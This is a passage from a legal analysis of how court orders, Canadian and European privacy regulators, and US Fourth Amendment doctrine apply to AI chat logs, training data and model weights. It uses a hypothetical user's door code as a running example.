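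In October 2025 the judge ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats deleted after 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, and Suarez and Mieczkowski note that the plaintiffs could seek them. So for about four and a half months, deleting a chat removed it from the user's screen but not from OpenAI's storage.

The court separately ordered OpenAI to produce logs. The news organizations had first asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and produce only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Judge Wang rejected this in November 2025, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that the other conversations could still help show whether ChatGPT competes with the plaintiffs' work, which matters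 to OpenAI's fair use defence.

Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere" but found three safeguards sufficient: the sample was a small part of the whole, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order limited who could see the logs. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls, because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*, he considered their privacy interests weaker for that reason. Lawyer Monthly reported that no one contested OpenAI's ownership of the logs. Even if that is correct, it settles little about who owns them, because the users were not there to object.

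Any one user was unlikely to be in the sample. The National Law Review put OpenAI's store at tens of billions of logs. If it held 20 billion and the sample was random, each conversation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. For someone with 40 conversations, the chance that at least one was selected would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%

The law firm Anderson Kill reports that the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise accounts. OpenAI therefore did not hand over the deleted chats that Judge Wang had made it save. The firm also says it is unclear how well OpenAI removed identifying details. If Mara had been a ChatGPT user, OpenAI might have removed her name but left in the details about the cat, the holiday and the neighbour.

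In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI copyright cases, she told the two sides to agree on how to de-identify the logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT repeating copyrighted books and articles. A small sample gives little protection if the court can enlarge it later, as it did with this second order.

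OpenAI also faces complaints that it kept too little data. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organizations asked the court to punish the company for deleting logs and concealing tools that could search them. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright claims in November 2026.

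### The Canadian findings

The New York orders concern the duties a company has because it holds data. The four Canadian regulators who reported on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in May 2026 asked what OpenAI owed people because it had chosen to train on their data. They also considered measures OpenAI introduced later.

They accepted training on chats as an appropriate purpose because it served a legitimate need, and they thought the benefits were proportionate to the risk that remained after OpenAI had filtered the chats and unlinked them from accounts. But they found that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information from public web pages, which made up most of the training data.

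The regulators considered consent separately from whether OpenAI's purpose was appropriate. OpenAI argued that people who used ChatGPT had implicitly agreed to training. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators found that the company needed express consent, because sensitive information got past the filters and most users would not have expected training or human review. Quebec's regulator found the notice adequate for people with accounts or the mobile app but not for users of the free web version. It also found that the law required training on chats to be off by default.

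The regulators could consistently rely on the filters to accept the purpose and then find them inadequate, because they were answering different questions. A filter can reduce the risk enough to make a practice reasonable and still let through enough about people's health or sex lives that the company ought to ask permission first.

The three regulators also treated personal information in ChatGPT's answers as a disclosure by OpenAI, so the company needed express consent if the information was sensitive or unexpected. That makes OpenAI responsible for the personal information a stranger gets out of the model, regardless of how the model stores it.

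On access, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts found that OpenAI's export tool gave users files that were hard to read and sometimes incomplete. If OpenAI could not verify that training data was about the person asking, it told them only whether their name appeared in the data. The regulators recognized the technical difficulty but did not accept it as an excuse, because OpenAI had created much of the problem by collecting so much data. They also faulted its handling of correction and deletion. On accountability, they found that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without first measuring how accurate its statements about people were or finishing a policy on how long to keep their data.

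OpenAI disagreed with most of this but promised changes, including clearer data exports, quarterly progress reports, and a warning to signed-out users, before their first message, that OpenAI may review their chats and train on them. The federal regulator called the complaint well founded and conditionally resolved. Quebec's regulator left consent and retention unresolved. Alberta and British Columbia found that OpenAI could not obtain valid consent for the scraped web data under their laws. The outcome is weaker than the findings suggest. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026-IR-01* (2026) notes that the federal office can only make recommendations, while the provincial regulators can issue orders.

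A European controller can sometimes train on users' data without their consent if the training is necessary for a "legitimate interest" and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. In May 2025 a court in Cologne accepted this basis for Meta's plan to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts when it rejected an urgent request to stop the plan. Private chats are a harder case, because users have more reason to expect that nobody else will see them.

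### Whether weights are personal data

If the model's weights contain personal data, whoever uses them may have to answer Mara's requests about the model itself. Otherwise, her rights cover only the logs, the pooled data and the model's answers.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, makes the most influential argument that a model's weights don't contain personal data. A typical program splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training makes "ller" more likely after "Mü" in some contexts, but this is a fact about language, not about a woman called Mia. The Commissioner then compared weights with things the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person, but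 the Commissioner concluded that tokens and the relationships between them do not.

The Commissioner knew that researchers had extracted training text from models. But European law counts only means of identification that are legal and don't take disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise, may break German law, and requires the original data to confirm that an answer is real. Nasr and colleagues had estimated that one attack cost about $200, but the Commissioner replied that this covered only the queries, not the expertise or checking the results against terabytes of text.

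It follows that storing a model is not processing personal data, and that people can demand access, correction or deletion for a chatbot's input and output but not for the model. It also follows that a company can lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully, though the training must still comply with the law.

The argument about tokens is weak. A computer stores every document as numbers, and splitting a name into pieces protects nobody if the system reliably puts them back together. Most weights probably do reflect general patterns, but a memorized phone number isn't one. The argument about effort is better, especially for text that appeared once in a huge pool. But an attacker doesn't always need the training data to check an answer, since a burglar could test Mara's code at her front door.

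The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position that December. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. Information that a model stores in mathematical form can still relate to a person. A model built to imitate someone's voice, for example, cannot be anonymous.

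For other models, the Board set two conditions. For each person in the training data, the chance of extracting their personal data by any means reasonably likely to be used must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining it through queries, even by accident. Regulators should consider unintended uses, leaks of the model and direct access to its weights, so a filter on the answers is not enough by itself. The Board also mentioned membership inference as a risk.

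That standard fits the technical evidence better than a rule that weights never contain personal data. But it is hard to satisfy, because a few users' details could be easy to extract even if the average rate of memorization is low. A small ε for each user would be strong evidence that a model meets the standard, and failed extraction attempts would be weaker evidence. The Board does not accept a company's word alone that its model is anonymous.

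German regulators remain divided. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that the state's authority accepted in October 2024 that a person might be identifiable from numbers used to encode data. The federal commissioner opened a consultation on the issue in July 2025, and the announcement states that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

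BfDI did not have to decide who must be able to identify the person, but this may be the central question. The Swiss law firm Vischer argued in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) that the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the output. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in September 2025, in a case about comments that an EU banking agency had passed to the consultancy Deloitte with the names replaced by codes. It held that such data can be personal for the agency, which could link the codes to names, but not necessarily for a recipient that could not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed putting a similar rule into law. The Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 not to adopt it.

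Under that approach, the same weights could be personal data for the developer that trained them but not for a business that downloads them. The developer still has the pooled data and can tell a real answer from an invented one. Mara could then have rights against the developer that she lacks against everyone else who uses its model.

Copyright courts have also considered whether models store their training data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of nine German song lyrics, because simple prompts could reproduce them. The court held that storing the lyrics as probabilities made no difference. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy, since they stored no pictures. The Munich ruling undermines Hamburg's claim that models store no text, at least for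 text they have memorized. It does not settle whether stored text relates to an identifiable person. Famous lyrics also appear online far more often than anyone's door code appears in chats.

### When the weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them physically possesses a copy. The developer may still own the weights and set licence conditions, but it can no longer obtain every copy or switch them off. It could easily comply with a court order to produce the weights, but if a regulator ordered it to destroy them, it could destroy only its own copies.

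By Hamburg's reasoning, a company that runs a downloaded model has duties only for the model's inputs and outputs. If the model is not anonymous, however, the EDPB says the company may be a controller in its own right and should check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found the training unlawful. The developer may also have to tell the company about requests for deletion. This is feasible for a developer with ten business customers, but not for one whose model has been downloaded a million times by people it cannot identify.

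### What deletion can reach

Deleting a chat from the log store is technically simple, though a court can delay it, as in the New York orders. To delete the text from the training pool, the company first has to find it. OpenAI acts on a deletion request only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking. Even then, the company has to keep a record of Mara's details to block them from future answers.

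Retiring a model doesn't delete its training data. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and told regulators that it did not build its current models on them. But it keeps some old datasets as a historical benchmark "for scientific integrity purposes". It has promised controls to stop anyone using those datasets to develop models.

Because unlearning is unreliable, a regulator that wants to be certain has to order the whole model retrained or destroyed. The EDPB confirms that European regulators have this power. They can fine the company, restrict its processing or make it erase the data it used unlawfully. If it can't erase only that data, they can order it to erase the entire dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. They should weigh the harm to people against the cost and consider whether retraining would be enough. A company that trained on a million users' chats could therefore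 argue that destroying its model would be excessive, even if it had no legal basis for using the chats.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further in practice. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any face recognition models it had built with its users' pictures.

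The closest case to fleet learning involved Ring, Amazon's home camera company. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Ring let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and used the videos to train its algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the models and algorithms it derived from videos it reviewed unlawfully. Such an order removes a company's reason for keeping data it should not have used, because the company loses what it built from the recordings as well as the recordings themselves.

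None of these cases involved a large chat model. The orders against Everalbum and Ring came from settlements, so no court had to decide whether the Commission could impose them on a company that contested them. An order also binds only the companies it names. If a named company had already published its model's weights or used the model's answers to train another, destroying the original would leave the copies and the newer model in use.

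## The third-party doctrine and government access

The police may also want the data a company holds. Suppose someone burgles a flat on Mara's street, and detectives ask the company behind her assistant for every chat that mentions the street. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures, so the police generally need a warrant from a judge if obtaining the chats is a search. The judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence, and the warrant describes precisely what the police may search. If obtaining the chats is not a search, the Amendment doesn't restrict it.

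The third-party doctrine is the government's main argument that there is no search. Applied to Mara's chats, it runs:

1. Mara gave the company her chats voluntarily.
2. Anyone who voluntarily gives information to someone else accepts the risk that it will reach the government.
3. So the government does not conduct a search when it obtains the chats from the company.

### Bank records and dialled numbers

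Since 1967 the Supreme Court has generally treated government conduct as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators used subpoenas, which need no probable cause, to get a man's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had voluntarily revealed them to the banks and their employees in the ordinary course of business. This was true even if he had expected the banks to use the information only for a limited purpose.

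*Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended the third-party doctrine to the phone numbers that a robbery suspect dialled from home. He had given the numbers to the phone company so that it could connect his calls. The Court thought it didn't matter that the company used automatic equipment instead of a human operator.

If these cases applied unchanged to chat assistants, Mara would have no protection. She typed the note herself, and the company stored it for its own purposes and may have shown it to a contractor.

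### Emails and phone masts

*United States v. Warshak* (2010) challenged the premise that people accept the risk of disclosure. The government had obtained thousands of a businessman's emails without a warrant. As Suarez and Mieczkowski explain, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by a commercial provider. The judges compared the provider with the post office and the phone company, whose ability to open letters or listen to calls does not make those communications less private.

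Warshak's provider carried messages between him and other people, whereas Miller's bank itself received his cheques. The government could argue that a chat company is more like the bank, because Mara addressed her note only to its assistant. She could reply that she was using the assistant as a writing tool, and that a draft in an online word processor isn't a letter to the company that makes it. Her argument seems stronger, but *Warshak* doesn't settle the question and binds courts in only four states.

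In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered the premise that people share their data voluntarily. Police had obtained records of the phone masts that a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because they revealed far more than cheques or dialled numbers and because the suspect had not truly shared them. A phone creates the records automatically, and nobody can easily live without one. He was protected even though the phone companies kept the records for their own business purposes, such as finding weak spots in their networks. The Court called its decision narrow and left the third-party doctrine in place.

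### The Chatrie case

The latest ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He had apparently been talking on a phone as he approached. The police couldn't identify him, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to report which phones were in a certain area at a certain time. Google could comply because its optional Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres.

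Google first gave the police data, without names, for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including places outside that radius. The police then picked three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery.

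On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6 to 3 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. She found Location History even more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*, since it typically logged a position 720 times a day, compared with 101 for those records, and could show which floor of a building someone was on. Two hours of it could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, so the short period didn't matter. People also used it as a personal journal, and Kagan compared it with emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

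She also rejected the claim that Chatrie had shared the data voluntarily. The government pointed out that users had to turn Location History on and that only about a third had done so. But Google prompted them repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices might not work correctly without it. Google didn't tell them in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location. She added that almost everything on a smartphone requires people to turn something on, and that they do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

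The Court left the warrant's validity to the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that had heard the case, which was to decide whether there was probable cause for each of the three steps and whether the warrant described each one precisely enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found at least the last two steps unlawful, because officers chose whom to investigate further without going back to a judge. The police had first asked for more data on all 19 users and accepted a shorter list only because Google insisted.

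Chatrie may still lose, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in reasonable reliance on a faulty warrant. The lower courts had already applied this good-faith exception in his case.

### Gorsuch's property argument and the dissents

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would have abandoned the test based on expectations of privacy. He asked whether the data was one of Chatrie's "effects", meaning his personal property. Under Google's terms, it was the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Google had promised to protect it from unauthorized access, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. Google could use the data too, but Gorsuch compared this to giving a valet your car keys, which does not make the valet the car's owner.

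Mara's chat history would probably pass this test, since chat companies' terms usually let users keep their rights in what they type, and she can export or delete her chats. The copy in the training pool is harder to call hers, because she can't find it, edit it or stop others from accessing it.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent makes the best case for the government. He argued that Google, like Miller's bank, was not a neutral custodian, because it used location data for its own business, including targeted advertising. He also thought Chatrie had chosen to use a service that most Google users did not use. On property, he argued that Google had given the police a spreadsheet of facts from its files, not the files themselves, and that nobody owns the fact that Chatrie was at a credit union. By that reasoning, the police could learn Mara's door code from a model's weights without taking any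 document of hers.

Alito also called the ruling an advisory opinion, because the good-faith exception would probably decide the case anyway and Google had since changed how it stored the data. Justice Clarence Thomas joined that part of his dissent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not, but she agreed that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. The law firm Paul, Weiss emphasizes that Kagan's reasoning also covered emails, documents and photographs. Suarez and Mieczkowski are more cautious, because the decision concerns only location data. They say someone defending the privacy of chat logs should rely on *Warshak* for the contents and on *Chatrie* to argue that using a service does not surrender privacy. Alito wrote that search histories and Amazon purchases still fell within the third-party doctrine, but expected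 the limit to location data to disappear quickly.

### Whether leaving training on counts as sharing

Kagan accepted that Google used Location History to improve its apps but still treated the records as the users' own. So, at least for location data, a company's use of records to improve its products does not end users' protection. One can reasonably infer that the same is true when a company trains a shared model on chats.

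The government could rely on another passage, in which the U.S. Supreme Court described sharing in the normal sense as "wanting a third party to see or use it". A company can answer Mara's question without training on it, and she can usually keep using the assistant with training turned off. Anthropic's toggle reads "You can help improve Claude", which sounds like an invitation to contribute. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who leaves it on wants the company to use their chats.

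But leaving a default setting unchanged is poor evidence that a user wants it. Location History users had to turn the service on, and the Court still didn't think they had shared their movements, so people who never opened the training settings have a stronger claim. If the setting decided the matter, two people who typed the same sentence could have different constitutional rights, and Kagan objected to deciding protection feature by feature. The government's argument is more persuasive against someone who turns training on to help, or who presses thumbs-up knowing that this submits the conversation.

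Human review doesn't clearly make *Miller* apply either. The Court mentioned bank employees in *Miller*, but it found no protection in *Smith* even though a machine handled the calls, and in *Warshak* emails stayed protected even though the provider could read them. Notice may matter more than whether a person reads the text. The judges in *Warshak* said a provider might defeat its customers' expectation of privacy by announcing that it would inspect and monitor their emails. A clear warning about human review, like the one OpenAI promised Canadian regulators, might therefore help users make an informed choice but weaken their case against a police search.

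Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled users about reviewers at outside companies. If the allegation is true, it would be hard to argue that those users knowingly revealed their chats to the reviewers.

### Training and legal privilege

One federal judge has cited the use of chats for training as a reason they are not confidential. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning he was under investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents, because he had included information they gave him and later shared the results with them.

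In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff rejected this argument because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy said that it used inputs and outputs to train Claude and might disclose data to others, including government authorities. Rakoff cited the finding in the copyright case against OpenAI that users had submitted their chats voluntarily. He also held that work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit, did not apply because Heppner had made the documents on his own initiative.

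Rakoff's ruling concerned privilege, not the Fourth Amendment. The agents had a warrant, and Heppner's lawyers didn't challenge it. Privilege covers only confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, so it is a much narrower protection than privacy from the police. Rakoff didn't discuss whether Anthropic had trained on Heppner's chats or whether Heppner could have refused, and he ruled more than four months before *Chatrie*. Prosecutors will probably still quote him when they argue that training makes chats less private.

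A New York state judge reached a different result in a civil case. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports that Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a user's logs, which she considered protected legal research and work product. The same kind of chat may therefore be protected in one court and not in another, regardless of the user's training setting.

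### What the Stored Communications Act adds

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, partly because the Constitution might not protect data that computer companies held for other people. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) describes three levels of protection. The government can get basic subscriber details with a subpoena. For other records about a user, it needs a warrant or a court order under section 2703(d), which requires less than probable cause. For the contents of communications, it needs a warrant. The Act's text allows access to some stored contents without a warrant, but the *Warshak* court held that part unconstitutional.

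The Act covers services that let people send or receive electronic communications and services that store or process data for the public. Congress wrote these definitions long before chat assistants existed, but the lawyer Riana Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that they cover chat companies. Courts have long treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though no person is at the other end. By the same reasoning, prompts and answers are the contents of a communication, and the police need a warrant to get them.

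Training makes this less certain. The Act protects contents held by a storage or processing service only if the provider has no authority to access them for purposes other than storage or processing. A company allowed to train on Mara's note arguably has that authority. Mara could therefore lose some of the Act's protection by leaving training on, even if the Constitution still protected her. The company might also count as a communications service, for which the Act sets no such condition. But the Act would then protect only contents in "electronic storage", a phrase that courts have interpreted differently. No court appears to have settled the question for chat assistants.

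Whether the Act covers chat companies matters because the Act also limits what a company may hand over voluntarily. In April 2026 Google refused an administrative subpoena, which the Department of Homeland Security had issued without a judge. In its refusal email, *Regarding Your Legal Process* (2026), Google said that the Act generally prohibits it from giving the government any information about a customer. If the Act doesn't cover a chat company, that company would have to rely on the Constitution and its own policies to refuse.

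### Warrants for a known user's chats

Investigators increasingly use chat logs. Racovsky's *ChatGPT como testigo* (2026) cites a Washington Post count of at least 12 cases in two years that involved chat logs. In practice, the government seems to get a warrant when it asks a chat company for a suspect's conversations. Pfefferkorn describes an FBI warrant to xAI for a suspect's prompts to Grok. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for the content of chats, but xAI's also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

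In June 2026, lawyers for Richard Kim, a former chief executive charged with defrauding his investors, asked a federal court in Manhattan to block a demand for his ChatGPT records. They argued that it was too broad and would expose his defence strategy. Lee (2026), in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*, calls the demand a subpoena, but the judge's order calls it a warrant. The difference matters because a warrant requires probable cause. Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI to wait while she considered the objection, then refused to block the warrant. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, she left Kim free to claim privilege over particular chats later.

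Because there was a warrant, Schofield didn't have to decide whether the government could have obtained the chats without one. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found no federal ruling on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. There appears to have been none since *Chatrie*. Before *Chatrie*, lawyers on a panel described by the law firm Perkins Coie argued that existing cases required a warrant. The need for a warrant is now a strong inference from *Warshak* and *Chatrie* for a known user's chats, but it isn't a holding.

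Users also need a way to object to government requests for their data, which they may not know about. In August 2026 the ACLU told the Fourth Circuit, in an appeal over a section 2703(d) order, that companies must be able to raise their users' interests when they challenge such orders. If the court disagrees, a user's rights could go undefended, because the company would be the only party in a position to object and could argue only about its own burden.

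### Finding a user from a prompt

With a reverse warrant, investigators start with a clue and ask a company which users match it. Geofence warrants, like the one in *Chatrie*, use a place and time, while keyword warrants use search terms. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that by 2021 geofence warrants made up over a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States.

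Police have already used a prompt in much the same way. In 2025, federal agents investigating child exploitation had a suspect's online username but not his identity. He told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and he shared the reply. The Congressional Research Service explains that prosecutors used this exchange to describe the account in a warrant to OpenAI for his name, login details and internet addresses.

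Stanford CIS (2025) considered the warrant properly limited because it sought one user. A demand for everyone who had typed a common prompt would be much broader. Pfefferkorn pointed out that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list many accounts that way. She urged AI companies to refuse overly broad requests, because geofence warrants multiplied once Google began to comply with them.

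If 200 of the assistant's users mentioned Mara's street in the month before the burglary, and one of them was the burglar, a user picked at random from the 200 would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of being the burglar. In *Chatrie*, if the robber's phone was among the first 19, the equivalent chance was about 5 per cent. The government argues that probable cause concerns whether the company's records contain useful evidence, which is much easier to show. Chatrie argues that a warrant covering everyone in an area is like the general warrants that the Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent.

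Courts disagree about warrants that require a company to search all its users' records. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant because Google had to search the records of all 592 million users with Location History to find any matches. The Colorado Supreme Court had rejected that reasoning for a keyword warrant in *People v. Seymour* (2023). Police investigating a fatal arson had asked Google who had searched for the address in the previous two weeks, and Google found five IP addresses. The court held that people have a privacy interest in their search history under Colorado's constitution, but that the search terms kept the intrusion small. Suarez and Mieczkowski note that the court also required particular care with such warrants because searches involve free expression. They think this applies even more to prompts, in which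 people often explain what they are thinking.

*Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), a Pennsylvania case, went further in the government's favour. Police had asked Google who had looked up a rape victim's address in the week before the crime. According to the opinion, ordinary users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their searches, because they can avoid creating these records by going to a library or making a phone call. The lawyer William Fallon describes this as a holding of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, but the Congressional Research Service attributes the reasoning only to "the opinion", which suggests that a majority may not have agreed with it.

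*Chatrie* makes that reasoning less convincing, because Kagan rejected the idea that people give up their privacy by using a service they could do without. But she didn't mention chatbots or decide whether obtaining search records is a search. The Congressional Research Service still considered the question of keyword warrants open in September 2026.

### The training pool

If the police demanded the training pool itself, they would probably still need a warrant even though it contains no names. The data Google supplied at the first step in *Chatrie* had no names either. The U.S. Supreme Court told the Fourth Circuit to assess the warrant at every step, including that one, which suggests the whole process was a search. But the Court did not say so directly, and some Fourth Circuit judges had been more willing to protect location data that wasn't anonymous.

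Mara's copy in the pool is also more like the phone mast records in *Carpenter* than a personal journal. Most people don't know about those records and never try to see them, but the Court protected them, mainly because of how much they revealed. A million people's private chats would reveal at least as much, though in a different way.

Mara might find it hard to enforce any right she has. People can generally challenge a search only if it violated their own rights, and she may be unable to prove that an unnamed note is hers. The police would usually prefer the log store, where they can search by name. But if the company keeps training data longer than its logs, the training pool may be the only place an old chat still exists.

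### Asking the public model

A detective could also open an ordinary account and ask the assistant for Mara's door code. No case appears to decide whether this is a search. The government would probably say it isn't, because the detective used a public product as anyone else could. The Supreme Court has allowed police, without a warrant, to look into a garden from a plane in public airspace and to go through rubbish left at the kerb.

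Mara could reply that she never knowingly put the code where the public could find it. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police needed a warrant to measure the heat from a house with a thermal imager, partly because the public did not generally use such devices. The public does generally use chat assistants, so that part of *Kyllo* supports the detective's side. An elaborate extraction attack is further from normal use, as is a membership test using token probabilities that ordinary users can't see, so a court might treat these methods differently.

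The detective's legal position would also change if he made the company run the test for him because, as Gorsuch noted in *Chatrie*, the government conducts a search when it gets a private party to search on its behalf. An order requiring the company to test its weights for Mara's data should therefore count as a search, at least if courts consider the information in them hers.

An answer from the model would also be weak evidence. The assistant may have invented the code, and membership tests can produce many false positives, so neither the answer nor a test result would do much to justify a warrant to search someone's home.

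### Data that stays on the device

The law is much clearer about phones. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Federated learning keeps Mara's typing on her phone, where it has this protection. Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. But no court appears to have decided whether the model updates that phones send count as the contents of a communication.

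Police can still obtain data that is kept on a user's device. *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images* (Clough, 2026) reports that a judge refused to exclude all the evidence found through search warrants against a man accused of starting the Los Angeles fire. The evidence included ChatGPT images of a burning city from his phone. In a vandalism case described by the Congressional Research Service, police said the suspect gave them his passcode and permission to search his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens.

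Police can search one suspect's phone without involving anyone else. They can't use it to find every person who typed a particular sentence, as they could with a central log store. Local storage therefore protects people most from searches made before the police have a suspect.

### Leaks to other users

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and people acting on its behalf. If the assistant gives a burglar Mara's door code, neither the burglar nor the company has violated the amendment, however private the code was. If the burglar had found the code on his own and then told the police, they could probably have used it without a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed federal agents to re-examine a package that a delivery company's employees had already opened.

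The Stored Communications Act does restrict disclosures to private people, but only when a company it covers knowingly reveals the contents of a communication. A company whose model accidentally repeats a memorized code has probably not revealed it knowingly. Mara would have to rely on privacy, consumer protection or contract law against the company, and she might have trouble proving that the burglar got the code from the model rather than from her neighbour.
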